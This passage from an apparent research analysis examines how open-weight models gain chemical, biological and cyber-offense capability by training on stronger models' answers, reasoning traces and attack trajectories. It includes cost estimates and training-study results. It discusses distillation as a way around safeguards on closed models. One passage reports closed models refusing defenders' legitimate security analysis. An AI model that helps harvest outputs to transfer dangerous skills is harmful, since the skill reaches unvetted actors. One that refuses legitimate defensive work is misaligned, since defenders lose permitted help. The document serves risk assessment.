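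Style alone therefore can't explain the result, but it may explain part of it. If the distant fields taught the student nothing useful about the target, their 7% to 17% shows how much Claude's manner, or a general habit of giving careful technical answers, helps on this exam. That would be between a fifth and a half of the gain from the closest field. The paper describes the gain from distant fields as minimal and concludes that the method works only with similar fields. In the talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues said that other fields also help, "but somewhat less". The numbers fall somewhere between these two descriptions.

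Harmless answers can't fully replace harmful ones either. Training the same student on openly harmful answers gave a PGR of 50.9%, so training on the closest harmless field was about two-thirds as effective.

### Learning something new or showing what was there

The word "eliciting" in the paper's title fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model already knows. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, this typically closed about half the gap between the weaker model's performance and GPT-4's best. The labels contained many errors, and the weaker model could not have taught GPT-4 anything GPT-4 didn't already know. So a large gain after fine-tuning does not prove that the training data contained the skill.

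In the chemistry study, the student may have both drawn on existing knowledge and learned new material. On tasks where it stopped improving after 500 examples, the training probably brought out what it already knew, since so few examples can't teach much chemistry. Where it kept improving up to 10,000, it may have been learning new material. The experiment on different fields separates style from substance, but it does not separate these two effects. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between fine-tuning that surfaces latent capabilities and fine-tuning that imparts new ones. Applying its definitions here would be useful to defenders. If the closed model's answers mostly bring out what the open model already knows, its developer can reduce the risk by leaving dangerous knowledge out of its original training. This helps much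 less if the answers supply the knowledge.

### From written instructions to real ability

All of these results concern text, so they don't show whether a person could follow a student model's instructions. There is some evidence from biology that good text doesn't translate easily into good laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that on biology problems people can solve at a computer, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9 times). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices worked in a physical laboratory. The researchers concluded that existing tests may miss some of the difficulties of real laboratory work, much of which depends on skills that are hard to put into words.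 Participants in both groups, with and without the models, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Making a chemical weapon also takes practical work, so a PGR of 38.8% on written instructions probably overstates the help a novice would get. It may be a better guide for a trained chemist, who can fill in missing steps and notice some of the errors but also needs the model less. The study didn't test people using the answers, so it doesn't show how large the uplift is for either.

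Its exam is still more demanding than a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, because writing out a complete procedure is closer to what an adversary wants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry part of WMDP, warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability.

The open models in the study were already old when it came out. The newest of the four students, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from December 2024, and much better open-weight models have appeared since. It is hard to say how a stronger student would change the results. It may learn more from the same answers, but it starts closer to the teacher and has less to gain, as Qwen3-235B did with GPT-5's help in Brown and colleagues' biology test. If today's open models already match Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the eight tasks, the 38.8% figure is out of date as a measure of risk, though the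 relation between teacher and student may still hold.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or detailed critique so far. Independent confirmation would be especially valuable because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, although the finding that safeguards on Claude's answers did not prevent the transfer is unflattering to the company. An outside team would find the work hard to repeat exactly because the researchers withheld the precise tasks and rubrics for safety reasons.

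### What carries over to biology and cyber

The chemistry result makes similar transfer in biology more plausible, but we can't infer from it how large that transfer would be. The 16.9% in the table shows how training on biology affected performance on a chemical weapons exam, so it doesn't help with that estimate. In the talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues left open whether the method works in fields that depend more on knowledge, and gave biology as the example.

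Training on harmless answers may help less with dangerous tasks in biology than in chemistry. Chemists use many of the same techniques on harmless and harmful substances, so a student that has seen thousands of harmless procedures can apply the general method to a new case. If a dangerous task in biology depends on particular facts about one organism, harmless answers may never mention them, and the student would have to know them already. Facts it learns in fine-tuning may also be of limited use. *From Style to Facts* reports that models are generally poor at using such knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even if they can repeat it when asked directly. But much laboratory biology is also general technique, and for that part the comparison with chemistry seems fair.

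Harmless and harmful skills are closer together in cybersecurity than in chemistry. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so harmless training material close to the target is plentiful. Grading is also easier because researchers can run an attack in a test environment and see if it succeeds, instead of relying on an AI judge that misses half the mistakes. These advantages suggest that distillation should work at least as well as in chemistry. But the students in this study wrote a single answer to each task, whereas breaking into a network means trying something, reading the result and changing course, often many times, so a student could learn to explain an intrusion well from a closed model's written answers and still be unable to carry one out.

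## How many reasoning traces a small model needs

In the chemistry study, about 1,000 finished answers were enough for the student models to make a significant gain. A reasoning trace also includes the steps behind the answer, so a model may learn more from each example. Most of the evidence on this comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers can check a model's answers automatically.

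### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose the training example is 17 × 24 = 408. A student model trained only on the answer can learn only from the few tokens of "408". It may memorise them, and many wrong rules would also produce 408. A trace might instead read, "17 × 20 is 340; 17 × 4 is 58, no, 7 × 4 is 28, so it's 68; 340 + 68 is 408; and 408 ÷ 24 is 17, which checks." The student can nearly do each of these steps already, and training corrects it at every one. The trace also shows how to split a problem, catch a mistake and check the result. The student learns to work through new questions in steps too, so it doesn't have to produce the answer directly.

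The slips and checks in a reasoning trace help a model learn. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 mathematics traces, each consisting of exploratory thinking followed by a step-by-step solution. The model's average score on four tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. When the researchers deleted the thinking and trained the model on the solutions alone, it scored only 49.5%, lower than its score before training.

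Some traces are poor training data even if they reach the right answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that the student model has to learn to predict the whole trace, so missing steps, padding or unfamiliar phrasing can make the trace hard to learn from.

### From eight hundred examples to a million

Most projects in this field report scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and small differences between models mean little.

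In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, along with smaller models trained on about 800,000 samples of R1's output (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Two other teams soon used far fewer samples. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 traces from a closed Google model whose API showed its reasoning at the time. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 solutions, some by human experts and others by open-weight models including R1. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how far a much smaller student model could get with 1.2 million examples.

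| Project | Student size | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 before (%) | AIME 2024 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 32B | People and open-weight models | 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (closed) | 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 32B | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 800,000 | about 17 to 27 | 72.6 |
| Guha and colleagues | 7B | QwQ-32B (open-weight) | 1,200,000 | 15.0 | 69.0 |

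The three larger students are all versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Before training, the model scored 16.5% in Ye and colleagues' measurements and 26.7% in Muennighoff and colleagues', partly because one team averaged many attempts and the other used only one. DeepSeek started with a version not yet trained to follow instructions, so its row gives the other teams' range as a rough starting point. By each team's own measurements, a thousand examples or fewer produced between half and three-quarters of the gain that DeepSeek got from 800,000.

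The PGR with the closed teacher is also large. Gemini solved 18 of the 30 problems. The student solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards, so it recovered 70% of the gap. Making the student keep reasoning when it would otherwise stop raised its score to 17.

With about 17,000 traces from R1, Li, Cao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-32B from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME, a math test, but only from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Guha and colleagues' 7B student started lower in programming and gained more, going from 36.2% to 64.5% on one set of LiveCodeBench problems.

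Learning from a teacher model clearly helped. DeepSeek also trained a 32B model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting problems and being rewarded for correct answers. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An open teacher could also work. A week after their first release, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same 1,000 questions, and the student's score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 2024 contest and from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 one. They also tried traces from the closed Claude 3.7 and report, without giving figures, that these worked less well than R1's.

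The team also collected far more than 1,000 traces: it obtained them for about 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, partly by trace length. A student trained on 1,000 random examples from the pool scored 36.7%, against 50.0% for the selected set and 53.3% for all 59,000. But in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that students trained on carefully chosen sets of R1's traces scored only about one point higher than those trained on random sets. It's hard to say who is right, since the 13-point difference in the first study amounts to four problems. The number of traces collected matters to a provider because 59,000 requests are easier to notice than 1,000.

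Work published in 2026 suggests that the number of distinct problems matters less than it had seemed. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of training, repeating a small set many times works much better than repeating a larger set fewer times, although nobody can yet explain why. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found that models learned about as much from many traces for each of 500 problems as from a few traces for each of 16,000. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, and mentions an extreme case with ten.

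### Old ability or new

Muennighoff and colleagues think that their student model could already reason, because its original training included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that the ability must already have been there if so few examples suffice. That doesn't quite follow, because the 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, which is enough text to teach a new way of working, though perhaps not a new subject.

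One way to test the idea is to change the student's background. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B on their 817 examples. This older model has the same size and design as the newer one, but its original training included a smaller amount of good mathematical material. It scored 10.0% on AIME, against 57.1% for the newer model, so a few hundred examples are not enough for a poorly prepared student. But the result fits both explanations, because a student with a better background would also learn new material faster.

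Li, Cao and colleagues got more direct evidence by training copies of the same 32B model on versions of their data with damaged traces and comparing the models' average scores on the four mathematics tests.

| Training material | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Correct traces with half the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
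| Correct traces with all digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Correct traces with all steps in random order | 56.1 |

Students trained on traces with wrong answers kept two-thirds of the gain. This alone is weak evidence that the content needn't be correct, since a trace can be sound until its last step. The traces with random digits are stronger evidence, because they contained false arithmetic throughout and the student still kept most of the gain. Shuffling the steps removed the gain entirely, even though the words and length stayed the same. The students therefore seem to have learned how steps of reasoning connect rather than the particular facts in them.

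Yu and colleagues found the same with more students, from 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Training only on traces with wrong answers preserved 94.7% of the gain in mathematics. One 4B student improved from 13% to 35% on problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions, compared with 36% after training on correct ones. If it had been memorising content, it should have repeated the errors. When two larger students trained on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight, they improved on other tests nearly as much as with a random set of 3,000 problems. The researchers say this reduces the likely role of new knowledge but does not rule it out.

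The traces may therefore have taught the student a new way of working that lets it use knowledge it already had. I think this best explains the control results, but it accounts for only part of what students gain. Sun and colleagues sorted the AIME problems by difficulty. On medium problems, 500 to 1,000 R1 traces from any branch of mathematics raised a 32B student from about 10% to about 90%. On hard problems, students trained on that many traces scored about 25%. Each doubling of the data then added about the same number of points, until scores levelled off near 65%. On the hardest problems, no amount of this training helped much.

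Hard problems have many steps, and errors compound. A student that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), but at 98% per step it succeeds 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that students trained on little data could solve about as many problems as R1 given several attempts, but much less reliably. More data seems to make students more reliable, which matters a great deal in a long procedure. This may also be why some tasks in the chemistry study kept improving with more examples after others had levelled off.

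Even an ability that a student model already has may come partly from a closed model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some web pages in the original training data of DeepSeek's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

### Why small students gain less

The number of traces a model needs depends heavily on its size. The 17,000 R1 traces that raised the 32B student's AIME score by 40 points did not improve a 7B student, which scored 14.3% after training. Guha and colleagues put the untrained 7B model at 15.0%. Later versions of the OpenThoughts data raised 7B students to 29.3% with 114,000 examples and 60.7% with about a million, though the quality of the examples also improved. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested students trained on the 1,000 examples from *s1*. The 1.5B and 3B students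 each solved two of the 30 AIME problems, and the 7B student solved three.

Small student models also have trouble with long traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on either long or short solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The long solutions included reflection and changes of direction, and the short ones were direct. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for the Qwen2.5 family.

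| Student size | After long traces (%) | After short traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Teacher strength had a similar effect. The 0.5B student scored 20.4% after learning from a 3B teacher and 16.9% with a 72B one, whereas the 32B student scored 6.5 points higher with the larger teacher. The researchers suspect that small students lack the subject knowledge needed to learn from a strong teacher. In support of this, a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size.

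Small models can evidently still learn from strong reasoners, but they need more data, more suitable data or a better grounding in the subject. A mixture of long and short traces raised the 3B student to 45.9%, better than either kind alone. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from a mathematics model, reached 28.9% on AIME with 800,000 samples from one of the strongest teachers available. As of November 2026, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still lists the advantage of short solutions and the uncertain benefit of the strongest teacher among the known limits of small students.

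A better model isn't always a better teacher for mid-sized students either. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with R1, although R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on several of the tests. The chemistry study, where every newer teacher produced a better student, doesn't really contradict this, because its student had 70 billion weights and learned from plain answers.

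The models that are easiest to run need the most data, which is mildly reassuring about a novice working alone on a home computer, but less so about a skilled team that can train a 32B model.

### What the traces would cost

If someone buys $N$ traces of $L$ tokens each at a price of $p$ dollars per million tokens of output, then

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N \times L \times p}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The cost estimates below use an assumed list price of $25 per million tokens, a round figure for an expensive closed model. The trace lengths for the two smaller collections come from Muennighoff and colleagues, and those for the largest come from the long traces of Yu and colleagues.

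| Collection | Traces | Tokens per trace | Cost at $25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final set in *s1* | 1,000 | 4,700 | about $120 |
| The pool from which the team selected it | 59,000 | 3,600 | about $5,300 |
| As many samples as DeepSeek used | 800,000 | 9,000 | about $180,000 |

At a tenth of the price, every figure would be a tenth as large. The estimate leaves out the cost of sending the questions, failed experiments and people's time. Training a 32B student adds little to the cost. Muennighoff and colleagues used about 7 hours of high-end graphics processor time to train on the 1,000 examples and 394 hours for all 59,000. At an assumed $3 an hour, those runs would cost about $20 and $1,200.

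A small team could easily afford either of the smaller collections, and a company could afford the largest, so price is not much of a barrier. A more serious barrier is that providers of closed models now usually hide the full trace, so a buyer may get only answers or summaries.

### From mathematics to dangerous skills

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fields with checkable answers, so applying it to dangerous biological or cyber skills is an inference. Because researchers knew the answers, they could choose suitably difficult problems and measure small gains with confidence, which is harder to do for a laboratory procedure.

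Someone who can't check answers might still find distillation easier than the alternatives. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that reinforcement learning works poorly without a reliable way to reward good answers. Training on a teacher's traces doesn't need such a reward, and Guha and colleagues found that removing answers that appeared wrong didn't help significantly.

Errors in mathematical traces may be tolerable only because the student model has already learned the facts. If it has seen arithmetic millions of times, a false sum in a trace does little harm. In a laboratory protocol, the trace may get wrong a quantity that the student needed to learn. The student can't find that mistake by rereading its own work, and longer reasoning can't supply a fact it never learned.

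On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the student in *s1* improved from 49.0% to 56.6% and the one in *LIMO* from 48.0% to 66.7%. Yu and colleagues also found that when they trained on science questions, wrong traces worked almost as well as correct ones. These results suggest that the habit of careful reasoning carries over to questions about biology, though not necessarily to laboratory work. The evidence applies more directly to cyber skills, because it already includes programming.

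## Cyber agents trained on recorded runs of stronger models

A language model that attacks a computer system works as an agent. A program runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results, which the model uses to decide what to do next. To teach a student model this skill, researchers fine-tune it on agent trajectories, the full records of another agent's runs.

### What a recorded run contains

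A trajectory begins with the task. Each turn then adds the agent's reasoning, the command it ran and the output, which may be a list of files or an error message. A trajectory includes the failed commands that written solutions usually leave out, so the student also learns from how the teacher detected a mistake and what it tried next.

The training is still supervised fine-tuning, except that the student also reads the computer's replies. For a task $x$, the quantity to minimise is usually

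$$L_{\text{run}} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(a_t \mid x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $a_t$ is what the teacher wrote on turn $t$ and $o_t$ is the computer's reply. The student learns to predict the teacher's next move from everything that has happened so far.

Cybersecurity suits this method because a program can often check whether a run succeeded. Researchers can let a teacher try a task many times and discard the failures. A teacher that succeeds one time in ten has a 72% chance of producing at least one good run in 12 independent attempts ($1 - 0.9^{12}$), so even a mediocre teacher can supply training data made up only of successful runs. However, the program checks only the outcome, so a successful run may still have relied on luck or bad reasoning.

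### Flags and crashes

This research mostly uses two kinds of test. The first is the capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, which students and professionals play in competitions. The organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or file, and players solve the exercise by submitting that text. Two of the studies below used the same 323 exercises from three public collections: 91 at high-school level, 192 at university level and 40 from professional competitions.

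CyberGym uses flaws in real software. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 vulnerabilities that the maintainers of 188 open-source projects had already fixed. In the main version of the test, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the source code from before the fix, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. All of these are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. The test versions of the programs contain extra checks that force a crash when this happens. An input $x$ succeeds only if

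$$\text{crash}(\text{unpatched program}, x) \;\text{ and not }\; \text{crash}(\text{patched program}, x)$$

The second condition rules out inputs that crash the program for some other reason.

Earlier research found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In 2025, GPT-5, the best model Wang and colleagues tested, succeeded on 22.0% of the tasks. Scores have risen quickly since then. The *CyberGym* page of an online copy of Anthropic's system card lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview.

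### Three training experiments

An agent needs a working copy of the vulnerable system to practise on, but competition organisers often take theirs down afterwards. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated these systems instead. They gathered 6,188 write-ups in which competitors explain their solutions, and had copies of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3-0324 play the competitor and the computer. The copy playing the competitor did not see the write-up. The other copy used the write-up and the flag to invent plausible computer replies and give an occasional hint. The researchers kept 9,464 runs that reached the right flag and passed several format and consistency checks.

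Training on these runs raised the score of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight student model, from 22.0% (71 exercises) to 33.4% (108 exercises). Of the 37 additional exercises, 15 were at high-school level, 17 at university level and 5 at professional level.

Invented replies from an imaginary computer taught the student model to operate a real one, just as students in the mathematics experiments learned from traces full of false arithmetic. Here too, the student may have learned mostly how to work through a task, while its knowledge of commands and programs came from its original training.

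In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team then built working copies of 658 exercises from a public teaching archive. Two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted each exercise up to 12 times between them, sometimes with hints from published solutions, and produced 1,006 successful runs. Most took 5 to 15 turns, and a few took as many as 40. To keep easy exercises from dominating, the researchers used at most two runs per exercise, which left 486 runs from 274 exercises.

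After training on the 486 real runs, Qwen3-32B solved 103 exercises (31.9%). It had solved only five more after training on nearly 20 times as many simulated runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The amount of data mattered more for the smallest student, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 13.3% to 18.9% with the real runs and to 23.2% with the simulated ones. Qwen3-32B's score rose almost linearly as the number of real runs increased to 486, so more real runs would probably have helped.

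In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used flaws in real software instead of exercises. They turned public vulnerability records into tasks with the same kind of automatic check as CyberGym, and had the open-weight model GLM 5.2 attempt them. They then trained Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, on the successful runs and on material about fixing flaws and answering security questions. They call the resulting model OpenAegis. With one hour per task, it solved 58.1% of CyberGym, compared with 29.6% before training, and outperformed GLM 5.2.

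| Project | Teacher | Runs used for training | Student | Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-0324 (open-weight) | 9,464 simulated | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF exercises | 22.0 | 33.4 |
| CTF-Dojo | DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder (open-weight) | 486 real | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF exercises | 22.0 | 31.9 |
| CyberFactory | GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | Not stated | Qwen 3.5 | CyberGym | 29.6 | 58.1 |

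Some of what OpenAegis learned came from the researchers' instructions to GLM 5.2 rather than from that model's default behaviour. The researchers gave GLM 5.2 a written general procedure for analysing programs while it produced the training runs. It used the recommended exploration methods about twice per run with this guide, and about once in 20 runs without it. Qwen 3.5 used them about once in 100 runs before training, and OpenAegis used them 1.3 times per run, although neither had the guide during the test. The value of a set of trajectories therefore depends on how people direct the teacher model as well as on which one they choose.

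The software around the model also affects its CyberGym score. A long run can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. With the same weights, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of the tasks when the software summarised its progress shortly before that limit, 52.1% when the software kept the full history, and 45.6% with simple truncation.

General programming practice was a poor substitute for security practice in these experiments. In the Cyber-Zero study, Zhuo and colleagues tested a 32B model that others had trained on ordinary software repair runs. It solved 12.7% of the CTF exercises, while a general model of the same size and family solved 23.2%. Training it on the simulated security runs raised its score to 26.3%. This weakens the idea that any harmless coding data from a strong teacher would teach cyber skill, at least for models of that size in 2025. But recorded runs on CTF exercises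 also look harmless, because the exercises are ordinary coursework and the archive behind CTF-Dojo has users in 145 countries.

### What a closed teacher would add

The teachers in all three studies had open weights. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues say they avoided models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because of restrictions on using them for distillation. None of the studies trained the same student on runs from both an open and a closed teacher, so we can only estimate the difference. In *Feyospace-v1* (Li and colleagues, 2026), a seven-person team used some closed models as teachers and reported an average CyberGym gain of 23.76% from 164,269 trajectories.

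The CTF-Dojo results offer some indirect evidence that open models can be good enough teachers. Without hints, the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2% of the 658 training exercises and DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 30.4%. With repeated attempts and some hints, the two open teachers together solved 42%. Claude would also have solved more with the same help, but the open teachers solved enough to produce a useful training set.

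A better teacher also improved the student by less than the gap between the teachers. On the 323 test exercises, DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 30.3% and Qwen3-Coder 24.5%, a gap of nearly 6 points. A 32B student trained only on DeepSeek's runs scored 31.3%, and one trained only on Qwen3-Coder's scored 29.4%, a gap of about 2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.0%, almost 9 points above DeepSeek. If the same ratio held, training on its runs instead of DeepSeek's would have added about 3 points to the student's score. This estimate rests on only two teachers and a difference of six exercises between their students, but the results give no sign that a closed teacher was essential.

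Open teachers have become much better since then. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the effects of delaying open releases, reports that leading open-weight models now perform about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed models did four to seven months earlier. Build Fast with AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review* gives the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash a score of 88.1% on CyberGym. That is higher than Claude Mythos Preview's 83% and far above OpenAegis's score, although the test conditions may differ. Someone training a student on this kind of task could now use an open teacher at least as good as most closed ones.

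Open teachers are also cheaper to run. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $q$, each successful run costs $c/q$ on average. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports AISI's estimates that a long run of 100 million tokens costs about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, Claude would have to succeed about 70 times as often as DeepSeek to match its cost per successful run.

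This calculation does not hold when the open teacher never succeeds, because discarding the failures leaves nothing to train on. A closed teacher would therefore add most on long attacks, where open models are furthest behind. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours (The Decoder, *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*). The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open-weight Kimi K3 on it with AISI in July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security.

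A success rate of one in ten is enough to start collecting runs, and researchers have begun to do so. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 simulated networks and 5,541 recorded runs on them. Kimi K3 made most of the runs without guidance, and the rest came from guided attempts during construction. The records show whether each run succeeded fully, made partial progress or made none, so someone could also train on the useful parts of failed attacks. A closed teacher's advantage on long tasks may therefore last only until the best open model can complete them often enough to supply training runs.

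### Overlap between the training and the test

CyberFactory's 28.5-point gain is the largest of the three, but a problem with the measurement is that some training tasks come from the same two sources as the CyberGym test. Those sources are ARVO, a public collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, and OSS-Fuzz, the Google testing service whose findings ARVO collects. Of CyberGym's 1,507 vulnerabilities, 1,368 come from ARVO and the rest from OSS-Fuzz. Yang and colleagues do not report checking whether any training tasks also appear in CyberGym.

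ARVO contains a little over 6,100 vulnerabilities, and more than a fifth of them are in CyberGym. If the researchers did not exclude these when taking tasks from ARVO, the student may have trained on successful solutions to some of the test questions. Even without exact duplicates, it may have practised on other flaws in the same programs. The CTF studies were more careful about overlap. Cyber-Zero left out write-ups from the competitions that appear in the test, and CTF-Dojo removed three exercises that overlapped with it.

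Some evidence suggests that memorisation has little effect on CyberGym scores. Wang and colleagues compared older flaws with more recent ones and found no strong sign that models benefited from having seen the older ones in their original training. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which extends the test to finding and fixing flaws, reports the same. However, even if seeing an old bug report among trillions of words of training data doesn't raise a model's score, having just trained three times on a worked solution still could.

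The change in OpenAegis's working habits suggests that it learned a general method, and I doubt that overlap explains the whole gain. Finding out how much overlap does explain would require a test on flaws that were certainly excluded from the training, such as vulnerabilities found after the training data was complete. That test would be easy to run.

High scores also become harder to interpret. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst found that some apparent failures came from faults in the test, such as a description that did not match the patch. The company concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect adjustment to the benchmark more than better security work. The CTF exercises are too easy for today's best models. According to the *Cybench* page of the same copy of Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.6 solves all the professional exercises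 Anthropic uses.

### The same skill in defenders' hands

A software maintainer needs to reproduce a reported flaw before fixing it and to confirm afterwards that the fix works. CyberGym measures how well agents can reproduce flaws. An attacker could use the same ability to exploit a flaw before its victims have installed the patch. When Wang and colleagues let agents search freely through 431 open-source projects, the agents found 25 previously unknown flaws, which the researchers reported to the maintainers.

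Defenders also have a practical reason to want open-weight agents, because closed models often refuse security work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes how the AI company Hugging Face turned to its own copy of GLM 5.2 after commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack. OpenAI has responded to such complaints by offering vetted defenders a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found that the best open-weight models already matched the best closed ones at one defensive task, writing rules to detect attacks.

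The training studies measure these benefits only in part. Yang and colleagues present OpenAegis as a defensive model and trained it to repair flaws as well as trigger them. But their main results concern triggering, and they leave an equally rigorous test of its repairs to future work. They also write that people should verify users' intentions before giving them the model, but anyone who receives open weights can pass them on to people who haven't been checked.

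### From a crash to an attack

CyberGym gives the agent the source code and a description of a flaw, both of which an attacker would have to find or create. The agent only has to crash the program, whereas an attacker has to use the flaw to take control of a system and then do something with that control. Even taking control is much harder for open models than causing a crash. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks from 41 recent flaws in a web browser component. The best earlier open-weight model scored 24%. Both were well behind the leading closed models.

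Errors also compound over a full operation, as they do in hard mathematics problems, but over many more steps. An agent that had to complete 32 steps without retrying any would finish 3% of the time if it were 90% reliable at each step, and 52% of the time if it were 98% reliable. This is only an illustration, because real agents can retry and the steps of "The Last Ones" vary in difficulty. Still, training on recorded runs seems to make agents moderately more reliable, and that gain could matter more in a long attack than in a short exercise.

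AISI's simulated networks leave out part of the difficulty of a real attack because they have no active defenders and an agent is not penalised for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the joint evaluation concluded Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access. This is a serious ability because many small organisations have weak defences, but it is well short of breaking into a well-protected company.

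*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading agents under more realistic conditions in the first half of the year and found that they missed hidden ways in, gave different results from run to run and fell for defenders' decoys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both judgments may already be out of date for the strongest closed models. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying a model because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

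None of the three training studies tested its student on a simulated network. GLM-5.2, the teacher for OpenAegis, reached step 11 on average in the simulated attack "The Last Ones". OpenAegis beat GLM-5.2 at triggering known flaws in CyberGym, but getting through a network also takes skills that CyberGym doesn't test. Finding out whether the training improved those skills would require running both Qwen 3.5 and OpenAegis on the same simulated attack.

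## What a teacher's answers can pass on in biology

Researchers who train cyber agents can use a program to discard failed runs from the training data, but someone who collects a closed model's answers about biology can't. In an account of laboratory work with GPT-5, OpenAI points out that researchers can check ideas in mathematics without physical experiments, whereas most advances in biology depend on them. Suppose a teacher model writes ten laboratory procedures and only three would work. The other seven would stay in the student's training data, and they may read just as well as the three that work.

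### Knowledge, reasoning and hands-on skill

Laboratory work takes factual knowledge, reasoning about experiments and hands-on skill, and a teacher's text can supply some of these much better than others.

Facts are the easiest knowledge to put in writing, but many can't be worked out from general principles. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, says that much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and materials work, and that a model learns these from particular documents. A student model could learn them from a teacher's answers only if the answers contain them, and it would learn the teacher's mistakes too.

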